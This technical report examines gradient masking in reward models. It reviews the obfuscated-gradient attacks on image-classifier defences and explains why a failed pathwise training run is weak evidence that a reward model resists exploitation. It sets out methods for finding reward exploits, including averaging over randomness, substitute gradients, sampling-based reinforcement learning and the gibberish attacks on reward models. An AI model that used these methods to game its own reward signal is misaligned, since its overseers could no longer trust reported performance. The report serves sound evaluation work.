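# Gradient masking in reward models and how to test whether resistance to exploitation is real

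## What gradient masking is and why a reward model can show it

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attacker to inputs that make the model err, although such inputs exist. Attacks that rely on the gradients then fail, so the model looks more robust than it is. Researchers first described this failure in image classifiers.

The same thing can happen with a reward model, a learned function that scores another model's outputs in place of a trusted judgement. Suppose an engineer trains an image generator by following a reward model's gradient, and the generator never learns to get high scores by cheating. The reward model may be sound, or its gradient may carry no useful information, in which case methods that don't need the gradient could still find the cheats.

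### Reward models and three ways to optimize against them

Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". In this report, "reference judgement" means the trusted measure that the signal stands in for, which may be human ratings, correct answers or a stronger model's score, depending on the case.

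An exploit is an output that the reward model scores highly but the reference judgement does not. For image generators, *GARDO* (2025) mentions extreme colour saturation and visual noise, which a reward model can score highly even though they don't give people what they wanted.

$R(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the parameters of the policy, the model being trained (usually called the "generator" when the outputs are images). There are three broad ways to increase $R$.

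Pathwise training differentiates the reward. The output is a function of the parameters and some random noise, $y = g_\theta(x,\varepsilon)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[R(x, g_\theta(x,\varepsilon))\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\partial g_\theta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_y R(x,y)\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_y R$ shows which small change to the generator's output would raise the score. Using this gradient is common practice with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists several variants, including DRaFT, which carries the reward gradient back through the chain of steps, sometimes only the last few, and ReFL, which carries it through a single late step. Text is harder because choosing a discrete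 token breaks the chain of derivatives. The remedy in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) is to feed the reward model a soft, differentiable substitute for the chosen tokens, but the input that supplies the gradient then differs from the text that earns the reward.

Score-function reinforcement learning never differentiates the reward. It samples outputs, scores them, and makes the high scorers more likely:

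$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces $y$, and $R$ is used only as a number that weights each sample. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the identity to Williams in 1992 and treats GRPO, a popular training algorithm for language models, as a way to estimate it from a finite batch of samples. The older REINFORCE and PPO algorithms build on the same identity.

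Search generates candidates, compares their scores and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. The simplest version is best-of-n, which *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes as drawing n samples from the policy and selecting the one with the highest reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) names policy-gradient reinforcement learning and best-of-n as the two typical ways of optimizing a language reward model. Neither uses the reward model's gradient with respect to the output, so a reward model can be used in language training for years without anyone learning whether that gradient is any good.

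Pathwise gradients are useful mainly because they have lower variance. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a small experiment in which optimizers moved Gaussian distributions towards the high values of a test function. Score-based estimates were noisy and could fail to reach the target, while pathwise gradients were remarkably stable. However, the pathwise method needs the objective's own gradient or a strong surrogate for it. A reward model with masked gradients technically has a gradient, but following it does not help find higher rewards.

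### Where the idea comes from

In the standard setting, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ that is very close to a correctly classified image $x$ but gets a wrong label. A white-box attack can use the classifier's weights and gradients. It typically changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and moves the image back whenever it is more than a fixed distance $\epsilon$ from the original. A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs or works through a substitute model.

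Nicolas Papernot and colleagues coined "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that build a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradient because it labels an image by looking up the most similar one in its training set. They argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive doesn't work, because an attacker can find them using a second model. The attacker queries the defended model for labels, trains an ordinary network to imitate it, computes adversarial examples on the imitation, and tries them on the original.

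They tried this on defensive distillation, then one of the two most successful defences, which retrains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one. A one-step gradient attack computed on the distilled network failed, but the same attack computed on the substitute fooled the distilled network at every distillation setting they tested. A network trained on lightly perturbed images showed a similar pattern. Examples computed on the network itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on the substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained with larger perturbations and kept the attack strength the same, the two rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, so using the substitute gave almost no advantage. Training on small perturbations had therefore mostly made the network's gradients less useful to an attacker, whereas training on larger ones had made the network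 harder to fool at that strength.

Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, who had helped to devise defensive distillation, later wrote in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that it destroys gradients that attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error". Carlini and colleagues made the general point in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that masking may defeat attacks that work by optimization even if it doesn't shrink the space of adversarial perturbations at all.

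Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, explains masking in terms of a data point, its gradient, and the boundary beyond which the label changes. Real robustness moves the boundary further from the point, whereas masking leaves the boundary in place and changes the gradient's direction. Gomes also treats masking as a matter of degree and reports cases in which it was unintended. One network, trained only against a one-step attack, classified 71% of clean images correctly and 77% of images under that same attack, which should arouse suspicion. Against a many-step attack at the same strength, its accuracy was 0%. Training had lowered the loss by making the one-step attack weak, which researchers have likened to reward hacking.

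### Obfuscated gradients and the 2018 case study

Gradient masking was already a known nuisance, but it became an embarrassment when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They used the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that follows from how a defence is built, divided it into three types, and gave a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding is a good example. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change in brightness usually changes nothing. The answer is to run the defence as it is on the forward pass and to use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns roughly its own input, the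 identity function will do as the stand-in:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the original model on the forward pass and uses a differentiable stand-in only on the backward pass. The gradients are slightly off, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. Using the stand-in on both passes worked far worse or failed, because the attacker was then optimizing against a different model.

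Stochastic gradients arise when a defence acts randomly at test time. One defence randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, since $\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$ for a random transformation $t$. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over larger sets of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 32.8% under the designers' own strongest attack.

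Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimization loop $g$ on the image before classifying it. The gradient is a product of the derivatives of every step, and with enough steps that product shrinks toward zero or becomes extremely large. An attacker can avoid this with a change of variables, writing $x = h(z)$ and searching over $z$. The attacker chooses $h$ so that the loop leaves its outputs unchanged, $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, which means the derivative can be computed without going through the loop.

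Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The figures below show the accuracy left after the attacks, at the perturbation sizes used in the study.

| Defence | Type of obfuscated gradient | Images | Accuracy left |
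|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
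| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The images and the permitted perturbations differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend are for each defence alone, although their designers also proposed combining them with adversarial training.

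The attacks only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. The change of variables always defeats an ideal version of this defense, but the real version finds the closest image only approximately, which disrupts the attacker's example. BPDA succeeded against the real version 45% of the time. PixelDefend is another case where the type of masking doesn't strictly determine the remedy, since it has vanishing gradients but a stand-in on the backward pass defeated it.

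Adversarial training is the contrasting case. It trains the network on the worst perturbation that a strong attack can find,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $y$ the correct label. Ordinary gradient attacks on the resulting network do succeed some of the time, which is what one would expect if its gradients work, and Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. But the inner attack has to be a good one. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%. It fell to 30%, below adversarial training by itself, because the network had practised against an attack that the encoding had already crippled. Anyone who hardens a reward model by training it on exploits found through a bad gradient should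 expect the same.

### The same failure since

Although the lesson was widely read, defences kept failing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of proposed defences and adaptive attacks, including a later study that broke all thirteen defences it examined. Adversarial training has held up, but it scales poorly and reduces accuracy on clean images.

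In 2024, a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" looked like an exception. It combines a network's intermediate judgements on noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Its gradients even looked right, because following them from a blank image towards "cat" produced something cat-like. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking. They computed the attack on a copy that combined the judgements with a plain average instead of the defence's unusual rule, averaged over the randomness, and applied the resulting perturbations to the original. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. These figures are from the corrected evaluation. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found a bug in the first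 version that allowed perturbations ten times too large, which made the attack look stronger than it was.

The remedies can also overstate robustness. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, studied defences that "purify" an image through hundreds of random steps before classifying it. Computing exact gradients through so many steps had needed too much memory, so earlier evaluators approximated them, often with BPDA. Du and colleagues made exact gradients feasible by recomputing the intermediate steps instead of storing them. One purifier, built on an energy-based model, had a published accuracy of 54.9% under BPDA. On their version of it, accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.08% under exact gradients. For DiffPure, a well-known diffusion-based purifier, accuracy fell from the published 70.64% to 42.75%, so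 some of its robustness has so far been real.

Some defences that survive attack are really robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image. One did well against attacks through its own gradients but collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA, which is the classic pattern of gradient masking. Others lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks, and for the one tested most closely, attacks using the true gradients were the most effective or close to it. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that masking is also mistaken for real protection outside classification, in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data, and warns against "calling an optimization failure 'privacy'".

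### The generator in the attacker's place

Pathwise training on a reward model is a white-box attack on that model. An attacker differentiates a classifier's loss with respect to the image and changes the pixels, while pathwise training differentiates the reward with respect to the generator's output and changes the parameters that produce it. Training that finds no exploit is therefore a failed white-box attack, and the record above shows that such a failure can be very weak evidence that the reward model resists exploitation.

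*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more susceptible to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. If that is right, and the gradient gives the optimizer useful information, a reward model that withstands these methods has passed a harder test than one that withstands methods without gradient access. Where gradient masking is possible, we can't assume the gradient is useful.

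A reward model's gradients can be masked even if nobody designed it to resist attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary networks for reading marks on ballots that often gave one answer full confidence. When they did, floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero, and attacks stalled even though the models were undefended. Gradients can also be unreliable in language reward models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports that token-level gradients "can be noisy or semantically inconsistent". At least one result suggests masking in a reward model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, and found that it resisted their gradient attack entirely but could be exploited through reinforcement learning. They attribute the resistance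 to the model's rule of taking the lowest step score as the total.

The analogy is imperfect, and the differences mostly make a failed pathwise run weaker evidence still.

An attacker on a classifier must stay within a small distance of a real image. This keeps the true label fixed, so any change in the predicted label counts as an error without anyone checking it. A reward model usually has no such limit. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to produce strings of meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. A small edit to a sensible answer could not produce these strings. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original policy, which restrains the search somewhat, but it applies to the policy's overall drift and doesn't strictly limit how far any one output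 can go. This leaves far more room for exploits, and someone has to apply the reference judgement to the outputs the search finds, because a very different output with a high score may actually be better.

The policy also climbs the reward by the nearest slope, whereas a deliberate attacker would look for outputs with a high reward and a low reference judgement. If real improvement is nearer than an exploit, the policy will improve until the training budget runs out. The policy is also more constrained, because it has one set of parameters for every prompt, while the attacker can adjust each image separately. A promising direction in $\nabla_y R$ may therefore not correspond to any change that the parameters can easily produce.

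### The claim to be tested

"This reward model resists exploitation" is too vague to check. A testable version has to fix the outputs, the thresholds and the effort. Let $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ be the set of reachable outputs for prompt $x$, for instance all texts up to a certain length that pass the system's filters. Let $J(x,y)$ be the reference judgement, $\tau$ a reward that counts as high, and $\kappa$ a judgement that counts as low. The exploits are then

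$$E = \{(x,y) : y \in \mathcal{Y}(x),\ R(x,y) > \tau,\ J(x,y) \le \kappa\}.$$

Write $A_B$ for the set of prompt–output pairs that an optimizer $A$ visits within budget $B$, counted in gradient steps, reward queries or hours of computing. The claim of resistance is

$$A_B \cap E = \varnothing \quad \text{for every optimizer } A.$$

Most optimizers involve chance, so a careful version would allow each one a small probability of success. A sensible threshold $\tau$ is the score that a good honest answer to the same prompt receives, because training would do little to favor an exploit that scores lower.

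A failed pathwise run establishes $A_B \cap E = \varnothing$ only for the $A$ that follows $\nabla_y R$. Gradient masking is when this holds even though $E$ is not empty. A sound reward model and a masked one therefore give the same result on this test, and repeating it with more steps or other random seeds mostly misses the same exploits. A successful run, by contrast, proves that $E$ is not empty. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

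They would object to the budget because they think an artificial cap on an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, and that a defence that only slows attacks adds no robustness. That seems right for security. The optimization pressure on a reward model is more predictable, because it comes from the training run or search that the model's owner plans to apply. A finite $B$ is therefore defensible if it is at least as large as that pressure. For example, resistance to a thousand gradient steps is very little evidence of robustness if the real run will draw ten million samples.

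Nobody can try every optimizer, so a claim that a reward model resists exploitation should list the optimizers that were tried. Athalye and colleagues advise counting an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it, instead of reporting only the attack with the best average. Likewise, a prompt should count as exploited if any optimizer on the list succeeds on it. Most importantly, the listed optimizers should not all fail for the same reason. Score-function training and search both belong on the list because neither uses $\nabla_y R$.

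## Why sampling can find an exploit that the gradient does not show

Doing without the reward's gradient helps an attacker only if the scores of sampled outputs contain information that the gradient lacks. Whether they do depends on the shape of the reward and on how widely the policy's samples spread. A policy whose output is a single number with Gaussian noise is enough to show both effects:

$$x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

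Training adjusts the mean $\mu$ and keeps the spread $\sigma$ fixed. The objective is $J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}[r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)]$, where $r(x)$ is the reward. Both kinds of training estimate the slope $J'(\mu)$ from samples.

### Two estimates of one slope

Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive the two estimators by putting the derivative in different places. For this policy $dx/d\mu = 1$, so the pathwise gradient is simply

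$$J'(\mu) = \mathbb{E}[r'(x)].$$

For the score-function estimator, the derivative falls on the probability density $p(x;\mu)$ instead. A derivative of a density equals the density times the derivative of its logarithm, which for this Gaussian is $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2 = \varepsilon/\sigma$. Hence

$$J'(\mu) = \int r(x)\,\frac{\partial p(x;\mu)}{\partial \mu}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,\varepsilon].$$

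If outputs above the mean tend to score better than outputs below it, this average is positive and $\mu$ moves up.

For a smooth reward the two formulas agree. The standard normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\varphi(\varepsilon)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \int r'(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

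as long as $r$ doesn't grow so fast that the boundary terms survive. This step also assumes that adding up $r'$ recovers $r$, which fails wherever $r$ jumps. The score-function formula never needed that assumption.

$J(\mu)$ is a Gaussian-weighted average of the reward around $\mu$, with width $\sigma$. The score-function estimator therefore gives the slope of a smoothed copy of the reward, which has a slope even where the reward is flat or jagged. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) compared the two estimators on simulated physical systems, where collisions and friction produce jumps. They proved that the score-function estimator stays correct on average across jumps, and showed by counterexample that the pathwise estimator can fail. With a language model, the average is over the texts that the policy is likely to write.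 These texts have no simple notion of width, but the same reasoning applies.

In practice, the score-function estimator subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward, giving $\mathbb{E}[(r(x)-b)\,\varepsilon]/\sigma$. Because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero, the baseline does not change the expected value, but it can remove most of the noise. The examples below use $b = r(\mu)$, the score at the policy's mean, as Suh and colleagues do.

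### A staircase has no slope to follow

A reward model that gives whole-number grades might behave like $r(x) = \lfloor x \rfloor$, which rounds $x$ down to a whole number. Its derivative is zero except at the whole numbers, and a Gaussian sample with $\mu = \sigma = 0.5$ lands exactly on one of those with probability zero. The pathwise gradient samples are therefore all 0, and so is their average.

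The expected reward is not flat at all. Moving $\mu$ up carries probability across the edge of each stair, and the slope adds up the density at every edge:

$$J'(\mu) = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{k-\mu}{\sigma}\right) \approx 2\,\big[2\varphi(1) + 2\varphi(3)\big] \approx 0.99.$$

The score-function estimator recovers this slope. About 68% of samples stay on the stair where $\mu$ sits, score 0 and contribute nothing. Another 16% land higher and score at least 1, and the remaining 16% land lower and score $-1$ or less. Both groups push $\mu$ upwards. The estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so averaging a hundred samples gives a slope of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.16. If the outputs on the next stair are exploits, score-function training will move $\mu$ to them, while pathwise training will leave it where it started.

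The failure is easy to miss because the pathwise samples are identical. Suh and colleagues point out that, for a function with a single step, the gradient estimate is wrong even though its measured variance is zero. An engineer who takes low variance as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong estimate.

Replacing each jump with a steep ramp doesn't necessarily help, because the derivative is then zero for most samples and huge for the few that land on a ramp. Suh and colleagues reduce this to a random number that equals $1/\beta$ with probability $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 for any $\beta$, so the estimate is now right on average. But with $\beta = 0.001$, a batch of a hundred samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros. They call this "empirical bias" because the estimator looks biased at any normal sample size. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy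 Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, steep enough to resemble a jump.

Some real rewards are piecewise constant. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train image generators that need few denoising steps. Some runs added a reward based on the image's JPEG file size or on a sharpness score that counts the widths of brightness transitions. A pathwise method would get a gradient of zero from these rewards, but reinforcement learning could use them without any change to the procedure.

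But the advantage of sampling depends on $\sigma$. If $\mu$ stays at 0.5 and $\sigma$ is reduced to 0.1, the nearest edges are five standard deviations away. Only about one sample in 1.7 million lands on a different stair, and the slope of the expected reward falls to $3\times10^{-5}$. Score-function training would also fail here, for a similar reason: nearly all of its samples get the same score. A policy that has become almost deterministic is therefore a poor attacker on a staircase, and a failed reinforcement-learning run from such a policy is also weak evidence of resistance.

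### A ripple buries the slope in noise

The pathwise gradient can also be right on average and still useless. Let

$$r(x) = x + 0.1\sin(1000x), \qquad \sigma = 0.1,\ \mu = 0.$$

This reward rises steadily, with a fine ripple on top. The ripple is only 0.1 high but very steep, so the derivative $1 + 100\cos(1000x)$ swings between $-99$ and $101$. The samples spread over many ripples, so the cosine averages out almost perfectly and the pathwise estimate has the correct mean of 1. Its variance is $100^2/2 = 5000$, a standard deviation of about 71 per sample, so it takes about 5,000 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean. A single gradient has the right sign only 50.3% of the time. Plain gradient ascent without noise does worse, because it stops at the top of the nearest ripple, less than 0.0063 away.

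The score-function estimator barely notices the ripple, because it uses the ripple's height and not its steepness. With the baseline, one sample equals

$$\frac{(r(x)-r(\mu))\,\varepsilon}{\sigma} = \varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sin(1000x).$$

The first term has a variance of 2 and the second adds about 0.5, for a total of about 2.5. Three samples are enough for the signal to match the noise. (At other values of $\mu$ the baseline itself may sit on a crest or in a trough, which raises the variance to 3.5 at most.)

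Without a baseline, adding 10 to every reward would add $(10/\sigma)^2 = 10{,}000$ to the variance of the score-function estimate, making it noisier than the pathwise one, even though the change would not affect which outputs are better. Anyone who finds that reinforcement learning fails against a reward model should rule out this sort of problem before concluding that the model resists exploitation.

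The ripple also illustrates a general bound that Mohamed and colleagues explain. The variance of a pathwise estimate cannot exceed a limit set by the square of the reward's steepest slope. If the reward has only shallow slopes, the pathwise gradient must therefore have low variance, but if the reward is steep, the variance may be high. In tests with Gaussian samples, they made simple functions such as $\cos(kx)$ sharper by increasing $k$, and found that the estimator with the lowest variance at one value of $k$ could have the highest at another.

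### Saturation and rounding

Many scoring functions end in a sigmoid, which maps an unbounded logit to a score between 0 and 1. At a logit of 12, the score is 0.999994 and the slope is about $6\times10^{-6}$. Backpropagating through the sigmoid multiplies the gradient by this slope, which seems to mask it effectively.

Shrinking the gradient often has little effect on an optimizer's steps, because modern optimizers rescale gradients. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the sum of a small constant and the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) gives the full rule. If the whole gradient shrinks by a fixed factor, the numerator and the square root shrink together, and the factor cancels when the small constant is zero, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) states. The constant is usually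 $10^{-8}$, so the cancellation also depends on the gradient's original size. If a gradient of 0.01 shrinks to $6\times10^{-8}$, Adam still takes 86% of a full step, but if a gradient of 0.0001 shrinks by the same factor, to $6\times10^{-10}$, the step is only 6% of its normal size.

The rescaling also works only if every output is equally saturated. The sigmoid's slope is about 40,000 times larger at a logit of 0 than at a logit of 12. The optimizer receives only the combined gradient, so in a batch that mixes the two, the unsaturated prompts determine almost all of that gradient and an exploit on a saturated prompt has very little influence.

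Rounding is a more serious problem, because no optimizer can rescale a gradient of exactly zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 for any logit above about 6. Software usually computes the slope as $s(1-s)$ from the rounded score $s$, so the slope is exactly 0. In the 32-bit format, this happens only for logits above about 17.

Rounding can also defeat sampling, because outputs with different logits then receive the same score. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured how much such ties matter for models that score documents by relevance to a query. When one model ran in bfloat16, its result on a standard ranking measure could vary by 25.6 percentage points depending on how the software ordered tied documents. Converting only the final scoring step to 32 bits reduced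 this variation to 1.1 points. The ties had also made that model look better than another model that actually performed better. These were retrieval models, but a reward model that ends in a low-precision sigmoid would produce ties in the same way. Attacking the logit directly avoids both the zero slope and most of the ties.

### What survives when the differences are tiny

As long as rounding leaves some difference between scores, best-of-n is indifferent to its size, because only the ordering matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise by replacing each score with its quantile $u$, the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. The quantile of the selected output has density

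$$n\,u^{\,n-1},$$

in which the scores themselves no longer appear. Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the selection unchanged, and a sigmoid is strictly increasing. An output with a logit of 14 therefore beats one with a logit of 13 even though their sigmoid scores differ by about one part in 700,000. A gradient mask made only of a saturating curve does nothing against best-of-n. The staircase removes the ordering within a stair, but the ordering between stairs remains.

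Policy-gradient training depends on the size of the differences between rewards, because the reward weights each sample. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy is likely to produce, the policy gradient nearly vanishes, however accurately the model ranks those outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The same reward model can also give well-separated scores to one language model's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so an attack that stalled with one starting policy might succeed with a different one.

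GRPO partly gets around this by standardizing the rewards. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

which replaces the raw reward as the weight on that sample. Zhang and colleagues used this method for their gibberish attack. Suppose that four outputs have logits of 11, 12, 13 and 14. Their sigmoid scores differ by less than 0.00002, but their advantages are about $-1.6$, $0.1$, $0.7$ and $0.9$. The spacing is distorted, since standardizing the logits themselves would give $-1.3$, $-0.4$, $0.4$ and $1.3$, but the differences are back to a useful size.

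Implementation details can undo this. Programmers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant were 0.0001, the advantages in this example would shrink about 17-fold. It also matters which outputs are standardized together. Tighkhorshid and colleagues standardize across the whole batch rather than within each prompt's group. That suited their purpose, but in a batch with widely varying scores, four outputs that all score close to 1 would get almost the same advantage.

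Developers of image generators see the magnification as a defect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, observe that reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and that dividing by the resulting small standard deviation enlarges noise and bias along with any real difference in quality. They blame this for the reward hacking in their runs, where one reward model pushed the generator towards oversaturated images and another towards unnaturally dark ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also derives that the standardized advantage is a biased estimate that can greatly overstate the true one. It suggests filtering out prompts with low reward variance across samples and adjusting the division by the standard deviation.

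The same magnification helps someone attacking a reward model, because it turns a slight bias in a nearly flat reward into a strong training signal. Both fixes would weaken the attack where the reward is flattest, so an attacker has reason to be wary of them. Standardization does not fully solve the problem of low variance, however. It cannot separate scores that rounding has tied, and Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held in experiments with sample-based methods such as GRPO.

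### What the gradient can reach and sampling cannot

All three examples have a one-dimensional output, which favours sampling. Real outputs have many dimensions, and there a working gradient has an enormous advantage.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has $D = 786{,}432$ numbers. Suppose the policy adds independent noise of size $\sigma$ to each, so that $x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and the reward is linear near the mean, $r(x) = r(\mu) + a\cdot(x-\mu)$, with $a$ of length 1. The pathwise estimator returns $a$ exactly from one sample. The score-function estimator returns $(a\cdot\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$, whose total variance across coordinates is $D+1$, so it would take nearly 800,000 samples for the signal to match the noise.

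General variance bounds support the same conclusion. Suh and colleagues give a bound for the score-function estimate that grows with the number of dimensions and steps but does not depend on how steep the reward is. Mohamed and colleagues give a bound for the pathwise estimate that depends on steepness but not on dimension. Which estimate has lower variance therefore depends on whether the reward's steepness or the size of its input is the greater problem.

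The same image shows why sampling practically cannot find some exploits. Random noise of size $\sigma$ per pixel has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, or $887\sigma$, but nearly all of it lies in directions that don't affect the reward, so the scores of random samples vary by only about $\sigma$. The best of a million samples would raise the reward by roughly $5\sigma$, while a single step of the same length along the gradient would raise it by $887\sigma$. A good gradient makes it easy to find an exploit that requires hundreds of thousands of pixels to change slightly in a coordinated way. Best-of-n would almost never find it, because n would have to be comparable to one over the exploit's probability.

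Reinforcement learning can find an exploit more easily than best-of-n because it doesn't have to sample the whole exploit at once. Each update moves the mean a little, and the next samples are drawn around the new mean. In this example, with a thousand samples per update, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the true one, so progress is slow, but it can accumulate. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues produced is evidence that such a process can end up very far from ordinary text.

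The calculation overstates how noisy the score-function estimate is for real generators, because they don't add independent noise to each pixel. Their samples vary mostly among plausible images, which have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. But this also means the policy will rarely sample the unnatural pixel patterns that a gradient through the reward model would point to.

### Comparisons of the two in practice

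Tighkhorshid and colleagues also think that direct access to the reward's gradient makes pathwise training more prone to reward hacking. They add that reinforcement learning follows that gradient only in expectation and after the policy's noise has smoothed it. They compared the two methods using the same rewards, starting weights and budget, and measured the results with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

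| Images | Reward | FID with pathwise training | FID with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64 | One image encoder | 21.72 | 18.84 |
| ImageNet-64 | Four encoders or similarity measures | 19.76 | 18.60 |
| COCO | One image encoder | 31.82 | 27.42 |
| COCO | Four encoders or similarity measures | 29.56 | 26.36 |

Reinforcement learning gave better images every time, although on ImageNet-64 the gaps are not large compared with the variation between runs. This could mean that pathwise training exploits the reward more, or that it optimizes worse. To fit in memory, the pathwise runs carried the gradient back through only some of the denoising steps, and they used a sampler without added noise. A worse image is evidence of an exploit only if it also gets a high reward. Reinforcement learning also had problems when the researchers trained past their fixed budget, as the reward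 kept rising while the images developed visible artifacts.

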